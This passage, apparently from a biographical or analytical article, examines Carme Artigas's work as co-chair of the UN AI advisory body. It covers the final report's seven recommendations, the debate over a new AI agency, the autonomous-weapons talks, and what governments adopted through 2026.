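A reporter from the UN Brief asked whether technology companies had too much influence on the advisory body. Artigas did not think they were overrepresented, and pointed to the members from academia and non-governmental organisations. She said that as co-chair she sometimes had to be "the referee", which had not been easy. But the trade-offs, she added, had produced the best of both options. Ndiaye agreed that the companies' presence was not a problem.

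She was right about the numbers. Only five of the 39 members worked for technology companies when the body began. Business did not dominate the consultations either. About 29 per cent of Pulse Check respondents reported a private-sector affiliation, while roughly half came from academia. The events included a trip to Silicon Valley, but also a youth summit on digital rights.

But the reporter had asked about influence, which a headcount doesn't measure. One of the two co-chairs came from Google, and SiliconANGLE (2023) had highlighted the executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in its report on the launch. Civil society had worried about its own access from the start. Global Partners Digital argued in its *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023) that civil society needed time to run its own nomination process, because its candidates might otherwise be underrepresented. AlgorithmWatch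 later asked for limits on lobbying by powerful companies.

The company members did not all defend large companies. Rajani (2024), who by then was running her own small AI company, presented the final report as a warning that *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations*, at least in that headline, which an editor may have written. Artigas told the Geneva reporters that private laboratories now did most AI research without having to publish it, and that monitoring should hold them accountable. There is no public evidence that companies blocked a particular proposal, but outsiders cannot rule it out without minutes or drafts from the members' debates.

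### "Majority consensus"

Artigas told the same reporters that the members had reached "a consensus" on the issues and the recommendations. On PBS she went further, saying the recommendations had gathered "absolutely all the sensitivities". The final report's preface more cautiously describes "a majority consensus" and calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Guterres had predicted about as much at Davos, when he hoped for a large consensus but not a total one.

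The preface does not state how many members disagreed or about what. The disagreement could have been one member's quibble over a sentence or several members' opposition to a whole recommendation. The recommendations also did not include the competition rules that some people outside the body had called for.

### The late report

In her May interview with Lusa, Artigas said she expected the final report between the end of June and mid-July. The terms of reference set a deadline of 31 August. By the Geneva press conference the date had moved to mid-September, and the report came out on 19 September.

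She gave the reporters no reason for the delay. The Opportunity Scan, which closed on 21 August, may be part of the reason. According to the UN page on the body, the members produced the report in under three months. That is correct only if the count ends around the end of August, because publication came 16 weeks after the Singapore meeting. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact three days after publication, so its negotiators had to rely on drafts and briefings for the advisory body's proposals.

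## The final report, her case for it and what governments adopted, September 2024 to 2026

In the interim report the members had described what global governance of AI should do. In the final report they proposed institutions to do it. The UN's text contains seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter digests each quarter.
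2. Governments, companies and civil society would hold a policy dialogue on AI governance twice a year.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, since even words such as "fairness" and "safety" have no agreed meaning.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund would collect money and donated resources for countries that cannot afford these things themselves.
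6. A global data framework would set common principles for AI training data and provide model agreements for sharing it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other institutions and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these recommendations would give the UN power over a government or a company. Artigas told reporters in Geneva in August 2024 that "people can decide to adopt or not", according to the UN's automatic transcript, and that Guterres would decide what to propose formally to member states. On PBS she called the scientific panel one of the most important recommendations, saying policymakers could not write sensible rules without evidence.

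### Seven countries and 118

Artigas's favourite evidence that existing efforts left out most of the world was a count in the final report. The members checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each of seven international AI initiatives. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

The sample consisted of the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The 118 countries that had joined none of these initiatives included nearly all of the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every Western country had joined at least one.

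Seven was the highest figure possible with this sample. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, only G7 members could be party to everything in it, and all seven were: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it depends on what the members excluded. They left out regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved just because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. They also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Poorer countries had joined those agreements, so including them would have reduced the figure to almost zero. The count is therefore a fair measure of membership in initiatives outside the UN, and the report labels it that way.

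Artigas was less careful at an industry conference in Santander that September, where she said the seven and the 118 applied to "all the great international initiatives", according to Newsbook's account in Spanish. The members acknowledged in a footnote that some of the initiatives are open to countries that did not found them, but they said this might not bring in enough countries quickly enough.

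### Her case for acting globally

In Geneva, Artigas gave three reasons for governing AI globally: equity, effectiveness and efficiency. By equity she meant that all countries should share AI's benefits and burdens, with room for each to experiment and adapt. She argued that governance would be effective only if it included countries with different views, which would otherwise compete by lowering their safety standards. By efficiency she meant connecting the many existing efforts so that they don't duplicate one another. She said the number of new international initiatives had risen from about three a year to six in 2023, and to seven in the first half of 2024.

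The argument from effectiveness is the most important of these, because it applies even to a country that doesn't care about fairness. On PBS she said that countries can compete for market share and talent, "but we cannot compete for safety". The argument is also the hardest to put into practice, because a forum that includes everyone can usually agree only on what its most reluctant member will accept.

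She also wanted people to stop confusing ethics, governance and regulation. On PBS she explained that ethics is how companies and governments ought to behave, and governance is the set of instruments that make them behave that way. Regulation is one of those instruments, alongside market incentives, oversight boards and treaties. In Santander she pointed out that all the large technology companies already had ethics guidelines, but that governance was what got guidelines applied.

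This distinction let her argue for global governance without asking the world to copy the EU. She told PBS that Europe had solved the problem in its own way with the AI Act, and that this way need not suit everyone. She asked only for a shared minimum, that AI should serve the common good and respect the UN Charter, international law and human rights. But by her own definition, governance needs instruments that make people behave, and the seven recommendations contain very few. They would produce evidence, meetings, standards and money, but no new consequences for a company that ignored its own ethics guidelines.

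Artigas called governance an "enabler" of innovation, meaning that people will adopt AI widely once they trust it. The figures she gave in Santander do little to support this. She said that 55 per cent of American industry and 77 per cent of Chinese industry used AI, compared with 15 per cent of European companies. American companies had reached that level without a law like the AI Act, so adoption evidently doesn't require strict regulation. The Act had entered into force only a month earlier, so her figures can't show whether it will help Europe catch up. She also said that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, had followed Europe's lead. That is doubtful for China, whose rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU had agreed on its law.

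Her argument about inequality was stronger. In Santander she asked how anyone could expect equal benefits from AI without equal access to data, computing power and talent. According to the final report, none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters was in a developing country. The members noted that this was only a rough indicator, since many of those clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. On PBS she said that the large models were trained on data from the Global North, so no one could claim that they served everybody.

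The fund and the network were her answer, but they would fall well short of providing equal access. The members wrote that it was "unrealistic to promise access to compute that even the wealthiest countries" struggled to get, and they aimed only to put "a floor under the AI divide". They cited a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. A fund could usefully help a country there adapt existing models to local needs, but would not make it a competitor.

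Artigas also overstated the stakes. She warned in Santander that there would be no global governance of AI if governments did not approve the proposals. But the General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI that year, and governments were going to vote on a compact that drew on the report, not the report itself. On PBS a few weeks later she was more relaxed, and said that the discussion should continue in society even if governments adopted none of the recommendations.

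### Whether the world needs an AI agency

Artigas did not want a new body, although some of the people whom the members consulted wanted one with "muscle and teeth". *This United Nations AI official explains* (Burleigh, 2024) reported the reasons she gave at a Fortune conference in New York that November. She said that many organisations, treaties and guidelines already applied to AI, and that a new agency would require a huge reorganisation. She cited the Geneva Convention for AI in defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property.

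This works for problems that already have an institution, but not for the safety of the most powerful general-purpose models, which no UN agency covers. Artigas herself had said on PBS that there was still no multilateral platform for cooperation on safety. In Geneva she had argued that UN agencies were too specialised to deal with a technology that affects every sector. Both remarks could serve as arguments for an agency.

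The members gave more political reasons in the final report. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. People who commented on the interim report had also pointed out that an agency can't verify compliance until a treaty sets the rules. The usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, fits AI badly. Nuclear weapons need specific materials, cost a great deal and are difficult to hide, and the members expected none of this to be true of weaponised AI.

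They did not rule out an agency, though, and listed what might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". Such an agency could set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that countries met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The best argument for starting earlier is in the same chapter, where the members wrote that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments that wait for a clear threat could be too late to deal with it. International institutions also take a long time to build. The members gave the example of chemical weapons, where the first limits date from 1899 and the full convention from 1993. If governments begin work on an agency only when uncontrollable systems are in prospect, it will probably not be ready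 in time. The members proposed that the scientific panel keep watch and the policy dialogue share information about incidents, which would warn governments but give them no means of acting together.

Artigas was probably right that governments would have refused an agency in 2024. Her argument that existing institutions made one unnecessary was weaker, as her own example of defence soon showed.

### The treaty on autonomous weapons

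Artigas told PBS that the advisory body's members called for a treaty in 2026 to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. She said the place to discuss the treaty was "the Geneva Convention".

She was roughly right about the report. In a text box on security, separate from the seven recommendations, the members noted that 120 states supported a new treaty and that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiations completed by 2026. They urged governments to follow up on this call but set no deadline of their own. They wanted "clear red lines" for unlawful uses, including reliance on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. This is close to a ban on the weapons most people worry about, though the members did not explicitly ask for one.

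She was wrong about the forum. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members meet in Geneva. The Geneva Conventions are separate treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the weapons convention and they decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

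Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at a conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening it.

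The 2026 target will therefore almost certainly be missed. A new AI agency would not have prevented this, because the same governments would have had to agree. But the talks had already gone on for more than a decade, and having a forum had not been enough to produce rules.

### What became of the seven recommendations

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 committed governments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but used weaker language on most of the advisory body's other recommendations. The General Assembly settled the details of the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution, though Artigas had left the Spanish government long before.

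| Recommendation | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created by resolution 79/325 | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue | Created by the same resolution, with one session a year | Adopted, but less frequent |
| Standards exchange | The compact called for cooperation among standards bodies; ITU and its partners opened a shared database in 2025 | Partly carried out |
| Capacity network | General support for training and partnerships in the compact | Not adopted as proposed |
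| Global fund | A request to Guterres for voluntary financing options | Deferred |
| Data framework | A UN working group on data governance in general | Changed |
| AI office | The technology envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025 | Changed, with a wider remit |

Governments took up the cheap proposals faster than the expensive ones. Poorer countries needed the opposite, since the fund and the network were the proposals meant to give them computing power and training. In February 2026 Guterres was still asking for $3 billion for a fund.

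The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, as the advisory body had wanted. It deals only with non-military AI and must avoid telling governments what to do. It first met on 3 March 2026, more than two years after the advisory body estimated in its interim report that regular assessments of AI could begin within six to 12 months.

On 6 July the panel presented a preliminary report and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The global dialogue opened in Geneva the same day. Over two days, governments discussed AI's risks, unequal access and human oversight with companies, researchers and civil society, the mix of participants Artigas had described on PBS. Many of the 118 countries had not been included in such talks before. Guterres said he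 hoped the dialogue would turn broad participation into action, which it had not yet done.

### The United States and China

The United States changed its position more than any other country. Under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and joined the consensus on the compact despite objecting to earlier drafts. In September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

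The panel and the dialogue cannot control anything, so the United States was objecting to what they might lead to. The Trump administration preferred to leave more to the companies. In September 2026 Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). That month Guterres publicly contradicted Trump's view of the danger, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

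China supported the UN's work and voted for the panel. In 2024 it had sponsored its own General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, the part of the advisory body's agenda that poorer countries care about most. In July 2025, less than a year after Artigas had said the world could do without a new international organisation for AI, China proposed one, the World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. But the proposal was more about cooperation and access than inspection, and would not have filled the gap in safety.

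### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026, two days after the weapons talks ended, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight. His request, made at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, was much firmer than what the advisory body had proposed. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop the framework within a year. The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), says he asked them only to "begin discussions". Those are very different requests to make of 193 governments, though he may well have meant that they should start now and finish within the year.

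He gave more detail to the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and matching safeguards. He wanted to hold AI companies to account in the way that governments do with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

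In 2024 the members thought the case for international verification had not yet been made, and they left enforcement for later, if the risks grew worse. Guterres now wanted verification and oversight, both among the tasks the members had sketched for a possible agency. But in Barbados he did not call for an agency, or say who would provide the oversight or what would happen to a company that failed verification. He told the Security Council to use the panel and the dialogue to build the cooperation he had in mind, much as the members had hoped when they wrote that their light design might one day need more authority.

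Other requests at the summit concerned work left unfinished from 2024. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of AI chips, which is close to what the global fund was meant to provide. Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, although the policy dialogue had been intended partly for sharing such reports. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate the framework.
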